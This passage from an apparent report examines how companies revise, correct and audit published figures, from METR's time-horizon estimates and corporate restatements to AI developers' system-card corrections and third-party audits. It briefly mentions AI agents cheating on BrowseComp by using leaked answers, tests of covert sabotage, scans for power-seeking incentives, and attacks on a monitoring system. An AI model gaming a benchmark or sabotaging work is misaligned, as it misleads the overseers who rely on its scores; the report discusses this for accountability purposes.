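METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models and published the old and new results side by side. The table gives both results for six of the models, in minutes.

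| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Mixing versions would mislead readers, even though most of the new estimates lie within the wide margins of error of the old ones. A reader who compared GPT-5's old horizon with Opus 4.5's new one would conclude that Opus 4.5 could handle tasks 2.3 times as long. The ratio is 2.1 if both figures come from version 1.0 and only 1.5 if both come from version 1.1.

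The revision also changed the trend. Horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. This raised the annual growth factor from 4.6 to 6.9, although the two versions covered mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it attributes to adding tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria". A rule for choosing tasks, written before the revision, would have made this side effect less likely.

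METR could not rerun every model because some were no longer available and the oldest, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. For the long-run trend, METR therefore joined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones without scaling them. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at about 196 days, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the old and new trends start from the same three figures. If the new tasks would have lowered GPT-3.5's horizon as they lowered GPT-4's, the joined series understates the growth between those two models.

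Because METR had changed both the tasks and the software, it also tested the effect of the software alone. It ran five models on the old tasks and three on the new tasks, using both the old and the new software each time. On the new tasks, the results were nearly identical. For example, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, but METR concluded that the software explained relatively little of the overall change. A developer that replaces a classifier and a test set in the same month could test the same way which of them changed its figure.

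METR's results page still offers both versions, along with the raw data, the code and a dated list of updates. In March, METR added a different type of entry to that list, a correction of a statistical mistake that had raised the horizon estimates for recent models.

Other people can use the public data to recompute the whole series with their own methods. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) did so for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts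 raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. One possible bias remains untested because testing it would require data that METR has not released.

### A procedure for changing a definition

These cases suggest six steps for a developer that wants to change a published figure:

1. Give notice by registering the new definition before the first period it will cover.
2. Give the reason, and state which part of the definition has changed. "We no longer count fiction" is a reason that outsiders can examine, while "routine evaluation updates" is not.
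3. Report both definitions for an overlap period. One quarter is the minimum, and four would show whether the ratio between them is stable.
4. Recast earlier periods if the effect exceeds the significance threshold. If the data are gone, splice the series and label the result.
5. Choose a new name if the concept has changed. A version number is enough if the figure still answers the same question, as with METR's move from 1.0 to 1.1. A rate that used to cover suicidal planning and now covers all emotional distress answers a different question and needs a different name.
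6. Keep the raw data and the old measuring instrument, so that someone can repeat the comparison.

The notice that accompanies the first new figure can be short. For the example above, it might read:

> From this quarter, the distress rate (version 2) excludes users who are writing fiction, because reviewers found that they made up more than a quarter of flagged users. Under version 1, the rate was 0.40% last quarter and 0.42% this quarter. Under version 2, it was 0.28% last quarter (recast) and 0.30% this quarter. Earlier quarters are available only under version 1.

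This covers most of what the SEC expects of a listed company that changes an operating metric, in about sixty words.

Keeping the raw data is the hardest step when the records are private conversations. Storing only the classifier's scores takes less space and exposes less about users, but the company can then recast past figures only for a change in the cut-off, because a new classifier has to be run on the text. Users also delete conversations, and if people in distress delete theirs more often than others, a recast from the remaining records will make last quarter's rate too low and exaggerate any rise since then. A company that has to delete conversations quickly can avoid both problems by applying the new definition alongside the old one before the records are deleted, but only if it plans the change at least a quarter ahead.

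## Correcting a figure that was wrong

Some published figures are wrong under the company's own definition, so a new definition can't fix them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, one slide gave the model's "coding deception" rate as 50%. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that the figure in the updated charts was 16.5%. Listed companies must follow detailed rules when they correct an error in their accounts, but few of those rules cover other figures.

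### How a financial restatement works

A restatement begins when someone, often the company's own staff or its auditor, finds an error. Audit Analytics also quotes a company that reviewed its accounts after the SEC sent it a comment letter, and notes that the regulator of audit firms sometimes finds problems when inspecting an auditor's work.

The company then judges whether the error is material to investors. Many companies used to treat errors below 5% as immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts 5% as a first step but not as the whole test. In its example, a company finds that several mistakes together overstate its profit by 4%, and it can't ignore them merely because the total is below 5%.

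A small error can matter because of what it hides. If analysts expect a profit of $1.00 a share and the company reports $1.00 when it earned $0.98, the 2% error hides the missed forecast. The staff's list also includes errors that make a loss look like a profit, hide a change in a trend, affect compliance with regulations or increase managers' pay.

If a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same amount, its profit is right, but its accounts can still be materially wrong. The SEC staff were also suspicious of small deliberate errors, because managers who adjust earnings slightly presumably think investors will care about the difference.

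If a company's past financial statements contain a material error, it must warn investors not to rely on them. It files this warning under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing major events between regular reports, within four business days of concluding that the statements are unreliable. Under SEC staff guidance (2008), mentioning the problem in a periodic report is not enough. The corrected figures can follow weeks or months after the warning. Some companies restate figures without this notice, usually because they consider the error immaterial to the earlier years. In a speech, SEC staff told companies to be well prepared to defend that choice.

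Lastly, executives may have to return pay, even if they did nothing wrong. Since late 2023, American exchanges have required listed companies to recover bonuses from the previous three years that executives would not have earned on the corrected accounts. If an executive's bonus was 2% of profit and the company restates its profit from $100 million to $90 million, the executive owes $200,000.

Most of this doesn't apply to operating metrics. Item 4.02 covers only financial statements, and the pay rule applies only when a company restates them. A company that has overcounted its users can therefore decide where to announce the correction, how many earlier quarters to fix and whether executives keep bonuses based on the old count. But it still can't mislead investors about anything material, and its top executives must certify the controls behind its disclosures. The reasoning in the 1999 bulletin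 is also useful for operating metrics, because the legal test of materiality is the same.

### Twitter's user counts

Twitter overcounted its users twice, both times because of a feature it had built for another purpose. In the first case, its count of monthly active users included some people who had used only other companies' apps, which sent login codes by text message through a Twitter tool. Twitter disclosed the error in October 2017. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Twitter miscounted its daily users from Q1 2019 to Q4 2021*, the overcount was about 1 million to 2 million users over three years.

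Twitter reported 328 million users in both the first and second quarters of 2017, then corrected the figures to 327 million and 326 million. The errors were at most 0.6% of the total, but they made a small decline in the second quarter look like no change.

The second error inflated Twitter's count of "monetizable" daily active users, those it could show ads to. In March 2019 Twitter began letting people link several accounts. Shacknews' *Twitter (TWTR) Q1 2022 results reveal incorrect mDAU stats* quotes the company's explanation that any action on the main account made all the linked accounts count as active. The error lasted twelve quarters and added 1.4 million to 1.9 million users in each, according to Search Engine Journal.

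Twitter reported 229 million daily users for the first quarter of 2022, up 15.9% from a year earlier, which implies a corrected figure of about 198 million for the earlier quarter. Growth from the uncorrected figure would have been about 15%, so an error of less than 1% in the user count would have changed the growth rate by almost a percentage point.

Twitter disclosed both errors itself, the second days after it agreed to be bought by Elon Musk for $44 billion. Campaign Asia reported that Twitter published the corrected values alongside the old ones, though only for the later part of the period. The SEC does not appear to have penalized the company for either error.

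### Facebook's viewing time

Facebook gave publishers and advertisers a figure called "average duration of video viewed", which was supposed to be the total time people spent watching a video divided by the number of people who played it. *Facebook Facing Class Action Over 'Miscalculated' Video Views Metrics* quotes Facebook's admission that it instead divided by the number of "views", which it defined as plays of at least three seconds. The total still included the time from shorter plays, but the count left out the people who had scrolled past within three seconds.

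The table shows the effect on an invented video, assuming that each person plays it once.

| | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Plays lasting 1 second | 6 | 16 |
| Plays lasting 12 seconds | 4 | 4 |
| Total time | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Correct average | 54 / 10 = 5.4 seconds | 64 / 20 = 3.2 seconds |
| Facebook's average | 54 / 4 = 13.5 seconds | 64 / 4 = 16 seconds |

In the second week, ten more people scroll past the video. The correct average falls by 41%, but Facebook's average rises by 19%. A publisher relying on Facebook's figure would conclude that the video was holding people's attention better. Techdirt's *Facebook Video Metrics Crossed The Line* (2016) points out that Facebook could fairly have based the average on all plays or only on longer ones, as long as it used the same plays for both the viewing time and the count. If it had used only the longer plays for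 both, the average would have been 12 seconds in each week.

The size of the error depends only on the share of plays that last less than three seconds:

Facebook's average = correct average / (1 − share of short plays)

Facebook told an ad-buying agency that it had overstated the average by 60% to 80%, which would mean that 38% to 44% of plays were short. Advertisers who sued the company put the overstatement at 150% to 900%, which would mean that 60% to 90% of plays were short. Nieman Lab describes an internal example cited in the lawsuit, in which Facebook reported an average of 2.0 seconds as 17.5 seconds.

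The error in Facebook's video metrics lasted for more than two years, according to Fortune (2016). Facebook found it and announced it on a page for advertisers in 2016. Rappler's *The perils of Facebook's pivot to video* reports that David Fischer, the head of advertising, said the company had fixed the problem as soon as it discovered it and put a notice in the product itself. The advertisers alleged that Facebook had known for more than a year before telling them, according to Meyer's *Facebook Admitted That It Was Inflating Video Metrics* (2018). Facebook agreed to pay $40 million in 2019 to settle the lawsuit, which it still called "without merit", according to Fortune (2019). The settlement did not establish when the company had learned of the error.

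### Wells Fargo's cross-sell metric

Wells Fargo's figure was misleading because the bank's description of it didn't match what it counted. From at least 2000 until the third quarter of 2016, the bank published a "cross-sell metric", which it presented as the number of accounts and products per retail banking household (Department of Justice). Investors took it as evidence that the bank was good at selling existing customers more products. The bank's annual reports for 2014 and 2015 described the metric as counting "products used by customers", according to American Banker's *SEC charges ex-Wells Fargo execs with misleading investors*. But the metric also included accounts that customers never used, and some that employees had opened without customers' permission in order to meet sales targets.

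Suppose a bank's customers are 100 households that have 600 accounts and use 450 of them. The average per household is 6.0 if the bank counts all accounts and 4.5 if it counts only accounts in use. If the bank publishes 6.0 as the average number of accounts a household uses, the figure is wrong, even if the bank added up the accounts correctly. An AI company would make the same mistake if it counted the accounts its classifier flagged and published the total as the number of users in distress.

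Outsiders exposed the problem. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the bank's sales practices in 2013, the city sued in 2015, and regulators fined the bank in September 2016. A review for the bank later found that up to 3.5 million accounts opened since 2009 may have been unauthorized.

In February 2020 the SEC (2020) charged Wells Fargo with misleading investors between 2012 and 2016. The bank paid $500 million, which the SEC said would go to investors, as part of a $3 billion settlement that also involved the Department of Justice. The former chief executive, John Stumpf, later agreed to pay $2.5 million. The SEC found that he had signed and certified statements that misstated "a key performance metric". The SEC also sued Carrie Tolstedt, the former head of the retail bank, for fraud, alleging that she knew the statements about the metric were misleading or was reckless in not knowing.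 The bank's board canceled or took back more than $100 million of the two executives' pay, although no restatement required it to.

### How AI developers label their corrections

AI developers have corrected several evaluation results and safety claims since August 2025. Anthropic lists corrections in the changelogs of its system cards and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI corrects its launch posts less formally. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* quotes the company's explanation for the GPT-5 correction. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) uses archived copies of a web page to trace changes to the figures for GPT-6 Astra.

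| Date | What the developer corrected | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5's coding deception rate | 50% to 16.5% | "screwed up numbers" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: Opus 4.6's score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images | 70.7% to 70.6% | "Fixed" |
| March 2026 | Anthropic: Opus 4.6's multi-agent score on BrowseComp, a web search test | 86.81% to 86.57% | "Updated" |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: a quote attributed to Mythos Preview | Deleted, because it came from Opus 4.6 | "Removed" |
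| April 2026 | Anthropic: how much of a monitoring system testers had attacked | The full system to "one key component" | "clarify" |
| June 2026 | Anthropic: the token limit in a test of Opus 4.8 | 1 million to unlimited | "Correction" |
| June 2026 | Anthropic: the description of a result in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | Not given | "minor error" |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2% | "fixes" |

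The labels are a poor guide to how important the corrections are. Anthropic used "Fixed" for a difference of 0.1 points but "clarify" for what is probably the most important safety correction on the list. Readers who believed that testers had tried to defeat the whole monitoring system learned that the testers had attacked only part of it. Anyone searching the changelog for the word "correction" would have missed this entry.

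OpenAI corrected GPT-5's deception rate from 50% to 16.5%, which reversed the comparison with its predecessor o3, at 47.4%. The original figure made GPT-5 appear to deceive users slightly more often than o3, but the corrected rate was about a third of o3's. The bar on the slide was already the right height for 16.5%, so the wrong number was probably a simple mistake. OpenAI corrected its blog post but left the original video online.

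OpenAI changed Astra's published hallucination rate twice within about a day of the launch, halving it and then restoring the original value. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was about two-thirds lower than Sol's on the original figures and almost four-fifths lower on the temporary ones. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made "fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Astra's rate halved and then went back. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common, but he wanted companies to report what had changed about the assessment.

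Anthropic's entries for Opus 4.6 are much more informative. They give dates, old and new scores, the cause and what the company didn't recheck. They also show that Anthropic corrected two BrowseComp scores differently. A better detector found three more cases of cheating in the single-agent test, and Anthropic marked all three answers wrong. The detector also found eleven cases in the multi-agent test, but Anthropic reran those problems without the leaked answers and counted the eight that the agents still solved. Both scores fell by 0.24 points, but the multi-agent score would have fallen by about 0.9 points if Anthropic had marked all eleven answers wrong. Rerunning the problems is reasonable, but the two scores no longer follow the same rule.

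A general warning doesn't replace a correction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns, as the Astra card does, that scores for older models may come from later versions of those models. If an old score changes, readers can't tell from this warning whether OpenAI tested a different version or made a mistake the first time.

METR handled a correction better in March 2026, when it revised its time horizon estimates, called the error a "mistake" and explained the cause. When fitting a curve to each model's results, its software penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR then looked for other weaknesses in its method and published what it found, including that Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% when METR left out publicly available tasks.

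Some errors are easy to catch before publication. A reader of the Mythos Preview card noticed a chart that gave the model a "dishonesty rate" of 80%, the highest of any model shown, although the context suggested that the chart measured honesty. In *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, the reader describes asking Opus 4.6 to look for problems in the card's charts and says it flagged this one first.

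### A correction procedure for safety figures

Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if its safeguards block at least 99% of the 5,000 dangerous requests in a test. It reports 99.2% and releases the model. A month later, an engineer discovers that the grading program counted 30 unsafe replies as refusals, so the correct rate is 98.6%.

The developer should already have a written rule for deciding whether an error is material. A 5% limit applied to the published rate would let this one pass, because 98.6 is only 0.6% lower than 99.2. But the number of failures has risen from 40 to 70, or by 75%. The rule should therefore use the failure rate, with an allowance for tests that have very few failures, where one more can double the rate. It should also treat some errors as material whatever their size:

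- The error changes whether the model meets a threshold or a commitment.
- It reverses a trend or a comparison between models.
- It overstates what the developer tested.
- Somebody made it deliberately.

The rule should not let errors offset each other. If a distress classifier wrongly flags 500 users and misses 500 others, the total is right, but it leaves out 500 people who may need help.

Once the developer knows a figure is unreliable, it should put a dated notice on the original document, even if it doesn't yet have the correct value. This is the useful idea behind Item 4.02. If OpenAI had marked Astra's hallucination rate as under review, readers would not have seen two different values presented as final. The notice also has to appear wherever the developer repeated the figure, including launch posts and videos.

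When the new value is ready, the developer adds it next to the old one and explains the cause. In the example, the full correction might read:

> Correction, 12 May: The safeguards blocked 98.6% of requests in this test, not 99.2%. Our grading program counted 30 unsafe replies as refusals. An engineer found the error on 9 May. The correct rate is below the 99% we require for release, so we have suspended access to the model until we can improve the safeguards.

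The last sentence depends on checking every decision that relied on the old value, a step that none of the AI corrections in the table mention. These decisions might include the release, a verdict on a threshold, the choice of safeguards, and statements to regulators or investors. The company may also have used the figure in later system cards as a baseline for newer models. If the correct value could have changed a decision, the people responsible have to make that decision again. They can do this reliably only if the company recorded which figures each decision used. The company also needs to rerun any other tests that used the same grading program.

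### Whether penalties discourage corrections

The main objection to strict rules is that they punish companies for being honest. Suppose a company finds an error in one of its figures, and correcting it would cost $10 million in lost sales and bad publicity. If the company says nothing, it has a 10% chance of being exposed, which would cost $50 million. The expected cost of staying silent is therefore $5 million, half the cost of correcting the error.

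Doubling the penalty for every wrong figure would give the company more reason to hide the error, because correcting it would cost $20 million and staying silent would cost $10 million on average. Correction becomes cheaper than silence only if the penalty for concealment rises by itself or exposure becomes more likely. In the original example, either a $150 million cost for concealment or a 30% chance of exposure would raise the expected cost of silence to $15 million.

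The three corporate cases fit this approach but are too few to prove that it works. Twitter corrected its counts without an apparent penalty. The advertisers who sued Facebook argued in part that it had delayed, and the SEC's case against Tolstedt depended on what she knew or should have known. The SEC's staff also distinguish between small errors that arise from routine processes and those that managers use to shape earnings. In their view, a company is unlikely to be acting reasonably if it leaves a known error in its books that it could fix cheaply and quickly.

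The rule on recovering executive pay applies regardless of fault. Taking back money that executives didn't earn is fair, but it also gives them a reason to argue that an error is immaterial. A developer that ties bonuses to safety figures should therefore let someone whose pay doesn't depend on those figures decide whether an error is material.

Leniency also carries a risk, because a company could publish a flattering figure at launch, when many people are paying attention, and correct it a month later, when few are. Outsiders can look for this by recording the direction of each correction. All four score corrections in the Opus 4.6 changelog lowered the model's scores. This shows that Anthropic was willing to publish bad news, but a long run of such corrections would also mean that its first figures were usually too high. Interpreting the direction also requires knowing the cause, since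 three of the four corrections came from better detection of cheating, which can only lower a score.

The number of corrections is a poor measure of a developer's accuracy. By that count, Anthropic would look worse than a company that never publishes a changelog, and a developer could improve its record by disclosing less. The reader who found the mislabeled charts thanked Anthropic for its past corrections and argued that publishing less would be the wrong way to reduce errors. A fairer measure is how many material errors outsiders found first, and how long the company took to correct them after learning of them.

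## Having a figure audited

An audit gives outsiders some assurance about figures whose raw records they can't see. Accountants check many figures besides profits, such as greenhouse gas emissions, and call this work attestation. The company measures and publishes a figure, and the auditor gathers evidence on whether the figure follows a stated definition. The main international standard is the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which can also apply when the auditor does the measuring.

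Suppose a developer reports that 0.040% of its model's answers were harmful in the second quarter, down from 0.050% in the first. It drew a random sample of one million answers each quarter, and its classifier flagged 400 of the second quarter's sample as harmful. An auditor can check the sample, the classifier and the arithmetic, but only after finding out how the developer defines "harmful".

### Suitable criteria

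Auditors call the definition they test a figure against the criteria. For a safety figure, the criteria are the metric specification. They have to be suitable, because otherwise two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same number. The Journal of Accountancy gives four attributes of suitable criteria under the American attestation standards, which roughly correspond to the five in ISAE 3000 that ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, explains.

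| American standards | ISAE 3000 | What it requires of the harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Relevance | It helps readers decide something, such as whether to use the model |
| Objectivity | Neutrality | It isn't tilted toward a low number, for example by leaving out the model's worst topics |
| Measurability | Reliability | Two qualified teams would get about the same count |
| Completeness | Completeness | It omits nothing that could change the conclusion, such as which products it covers |
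| No separate attribute | Understandability | A reader can tell what counts as harmful |

Readers also need access to the criteria. An opinion that a rate follows a secret definition tells them very little.

American auditors can ordinarily treat criteria as suitable if a group of experts developed them by due process, for instance by inviting public comment. They can't presume that a company's own criteria are suitable, so they have to check them against the four attributes and decline the job if the criteria fail. This check rules out vague definitions more easily than narrow ones. "The model gave complete instructions for a serious crime" is easy to measure, but it leaves out partial help. Deciding whether that omission makes the definition irrelevant or biased takes knowledge of AI safety that an accounting firm may not have.

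### Examination, review and agreed-upon procedures

*AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* lists three levels of service under the American standards: examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures. In an examination, the auditor seeks "reasonable assurance". CAQ (2022), an association of American audit firms, describes this as a high but not absolute level, the same as in an audit of financial statements. A review gives only limited assurance, and CAQ thinks readers are more likely to misunderstand how much that is. For agreed-upon procedures, which ISAE 3000 doesn't count as assurance, the auditor carries out a fixed list of checks and reports the results of each.

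The table applies all three to the invented rate, with simplified wording for the conclusions.

| | Examination | Review | Agreed-upon procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Inspect records, recalculate the rate, test the controls and the classifier | Mainly question staff and look for implausible numbers | Carry out the checks on the list and no others |
| Conclusion | "In our opinion, the rate of 0.040% follows the definition in all material respects" | "We are not aware of any material change that the rate needs in order to follow the definition" | "We reran the classifier on the sample, and it flagged 400 answers" |
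| What a reader may infer | The rate is very probably right under that definition | Limited checks turned up nothing seriously wrong | Those checks gave those results |

Suppose the developer's sample mistakenly leaves out spoken conversations. In an examination, the auditor would probably find the gap when comparing the sample with the server logs. In a review, the auditor might notice it only if the total number of answers looked odd. With agreed-upon procedures, all ten checks could pass because none covered spoken conversations. After any of the three, the developer could truthfully say that an outside firm had checked its figure, so readers should look at the wording of the conclusion.

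### Testing the harmful-answer rate

In an examination, the auditor compares the specification with the published sentence and with what the developer's staff do. If the specification counts only complete instructions but the website's label is just "harmful answers", the auditor should ask for a clearer one. The auditor can also run the two-team test on a few hundred difficult answers.

To test whether the data are complete, the auditor needs a count from a separate system. Suppose the server logs show 2.0 billion answers in the quarter, but the developer drew its sample from a database of 1.9 billion. The missing 100 million are spoken answers. The auditor samples them and finds that the classifier flags 0.10%, which would raise the overall rate from 0.040% to 0.043%. The published rate is correct if the criteria cover only text, but about 7% too low if they cover all answers.

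The auditor next reruns the saved classifier on the saved sample and should get exactly 400 flagged answers. Specialists then label answers without seeing the classifier's verdicts. Suppose they agree that 360 of the 400 are harmful and also find one harmful answer among 10,000 that the classifier did not flag. That scales up to about 100 missed answers in the whole sample, but because the estimate rests on a single case, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 550. The auditor can therefore give a firm opinion on the share of answers that the classifier flags, but not on the share that are harmful.

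Lastly, the auditor asks what has changed since the previous quarter and learns that the developer replaced its classifier on 1 April. The new classifier flags 410 answers in the first quarter's sample, where the old one flagged 500. Measured with the new classifier in both quarters, the rate fell from 0.041% to 0.040%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Nearly all of the published improvement came from the change of classifier. But 0.040% is correct under the current definition, so an auditor hired to examine only the second quarter could give it a clean opinion.

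### Auditing audience figures

Advertisers pay for audiences that they can't count themselves, so their industry built a system of audits long before AI companies published safety figures. American broadcasters set up what is now the Media Rating Council in the 1960s, after congressional hearings on the quality of ratings. The council writes standards for measuring audiences. A company that wants accreditation has to disclose its methods and pay for regular audits by an outside accounting firm. The council's members, who include buyers and sellers of advertising, then review the results and decide whether to accredit the company.

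This system uses shared criteria. Under the council's standard, an online display ad counts as viewable only if at least half of its pixels are on screen for at least one continuous second, or two seconds for a video ad. A website whose visitors scroll past an ad in 0.8 seconds can't get a better accredited figure by writing its own definition. Facebook agreed to an audit by the council in 2017, the year after it admitted inflating its average viewing time.

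The council can also withdraw its approval. In 2021 it suspended the accreditation of Nielsen's national television ratings after Nielsen undercounted viewers during the pandemic, and it restored it in 2023. Networks and advertisers kept using the ratings during the suspension because they had no accepted replacement. The shared definition is also an industry compromise, since an ad that is half visible for one second may go unnoticed. The full audit reports are confidential, so the public sees only who is accredited and for what.

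### EY's examination of Meta's figures

Meta's audit is a closer precedent for AI safety figures because it covered figures on harmful content. Every quarter, Meta publishes figures on how it enforces its rules on Facebook and Instagram. The most important is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that were of rule-breaking content. According to Sarang (2020), in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*, Meta promised an independent audit in August 2020, chose the accounting firm EY in May 2021 and published the result a year later. The audit opinion covered only the last quarter of 2021 and came 21 months after Meta's promise.

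EY carried out an examination, the highest of the three levels. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) contains EY's opinion on two claims. The first was that Meta had suitable controls over the figures at the end of 2021, and the second was that it had calculated five metrics correctly across 14 policy areas on Facebook and 12 on Instagram. EY concluded that both claims were "fairly stated, in all material respects".

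EY assessed the controls against the COSO framework, a widely used set of criteria that Meta also applies to its financial reporting. Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* describes how EY inspected records, recalculated figures and had access to dozens of employees. One control that would suit any AI developer is Meta's practice of computing each metric at least twice, with separate programs, and investigating differences of more than 0.1% before publication (Meta, 2022). Facebook acted on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech that quarter, so a discrepancy of more than about 17,400 would trigger an investigation.

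EY gave no opinion on Meta's content rules or on whether Meta had labeled content correctly, though those labels largely determine prevalence. Meta put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.02% to 0.03% of views, based on samples that at least two reviewers had labeled. If reviewers missed a third of the hate speech and made no other mistakes, the real range would be 0.03% to 0.045%, and EY's opinion would still stand.

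A figure would also still pass an audit if the company changed how it counts. Meta counts a removed Facebook post with four photos as five pieces of content, one for the post and one for each photo, but it counts the same post on Instagram as one. If Meta adopted Instagram's rule on Facebook, its count of removed content would fall even though it removed as much as before.

The document also doesn't make clear which criteria EY tested the numbers against. Meta's claim refers to metrics criteria "included as an appendix to this report", but EY expressed no opinion on the only appendix, which explains how Meta calculates the metrics. EY may have relied on the short descriptions elsewhere in the document.

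The most important point in EY's report for definitional drift is that when Meta changes how it defines and measures enforcement, any effects appear "in the period in which they are updated". Meta doesn't necessarily recast earlier quarters. The Post Millennial quotes a later enforcement report in which Meta found more nudity and graphic violence on both platforms, and more bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed the increases largely to better training and new procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. Although Meta disclosed this cause, an opinion limited to that quarter's arithmetic wouldn't tell readers how much of the increase was real.

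Meta's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes a group of experts in measurement, statistics, criminology and governance that the company set up in 2018 to assess whether its metrics were meaningful. An AI developer would need this kind of assessment as well as an audit, and accountants are well placed to provide only the audit.

### A proposal for auditing frontier AI

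*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and that they judge each developer's practices against its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The right-hand column of the table applies these levels to the harmful-answer rate.

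| Level | What the proposal describes | What the auditor might confirm about the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice; relies heavily on information from the company | The rate follows from the records that the developer supplied |
| 2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | The records match the server logs, and staff apply the definition as written |
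| 3 | Fewer assumptions still; not yet feasible | The logs themselves are complete |
| 4 | Rules out significant deception by the company; not yet feasible | The developer hasn't altered records or hidden a less flattering set |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of the proposal's authors work for organizations that already assess AI developers, including METR, so they have a professional interest in the idea as well as experience with such assessments.

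Two parts of the proposal address changing definitions. Auditors should be able to set the metrics and criteria themselves, rather than only confirm an approach the company has already picked. Each finding should also come with the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when they no longer do. For example, an opinion on the harmful-answer rate could expire on the day the company replaces its classifier. The company would then have to bring the auditor back to keep calling its figure "audited".

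### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, which isn't an accounting firm, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. It judges whether the evidence supports a claim about risk, a broader question than whether a number follows its definition. Anthropic's control over what METR publishes has changed during the year.

| What METR assessed | Access | Anthropic's rights over publication | What Anthropic had METR remove |
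|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | Details in one minor criticism |
| February report, automated research | Confidential supplement and details of a staff survey | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| August report, misalignment | Internal version of the report only | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
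| Acceleration of research, October | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The first row comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which shows what private access can add. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, which is the kind of gap in the data that auditors look for. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in a test of covert sabotage and thought the model's real ability was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but more inclined to suspect undetected problems in other experiments.

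METR also assessed Anthropic's five redactions in the public version of that report. It asked what Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether Anthropic had reasonably weighed them against the public interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. It considered the redactions broadly justified, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

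Anthropic's terms for independent evaluators improved in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR and set a rule that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can still require them to redact some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes (2026) in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms, although Anthropic made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions.

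Some evidence stayed private even without the veto. In its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind them. For an earlier pilot with four developers, by contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* notes that, apart from stated exceptions, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

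METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, though it did receive free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis (Bot Mutiny gives the terms). That removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not all of them. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR staff would fail the independence test for accountants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. SE Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's willingness to dispute Anthropic's verdict on its threshold is evidence of independent judgment, but it doesn't answer the objection about revocation.

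### One report, two reviews

METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report this year. Anthropic shared the first on 11 February, received METR's draft review two weeks later and sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR's second review dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR (2026) published both reviews, so readers can see which problems Anthropic fixed after an outsider pointed them out. If METR had published only the second review, the record would not show the first version's weaknesses.

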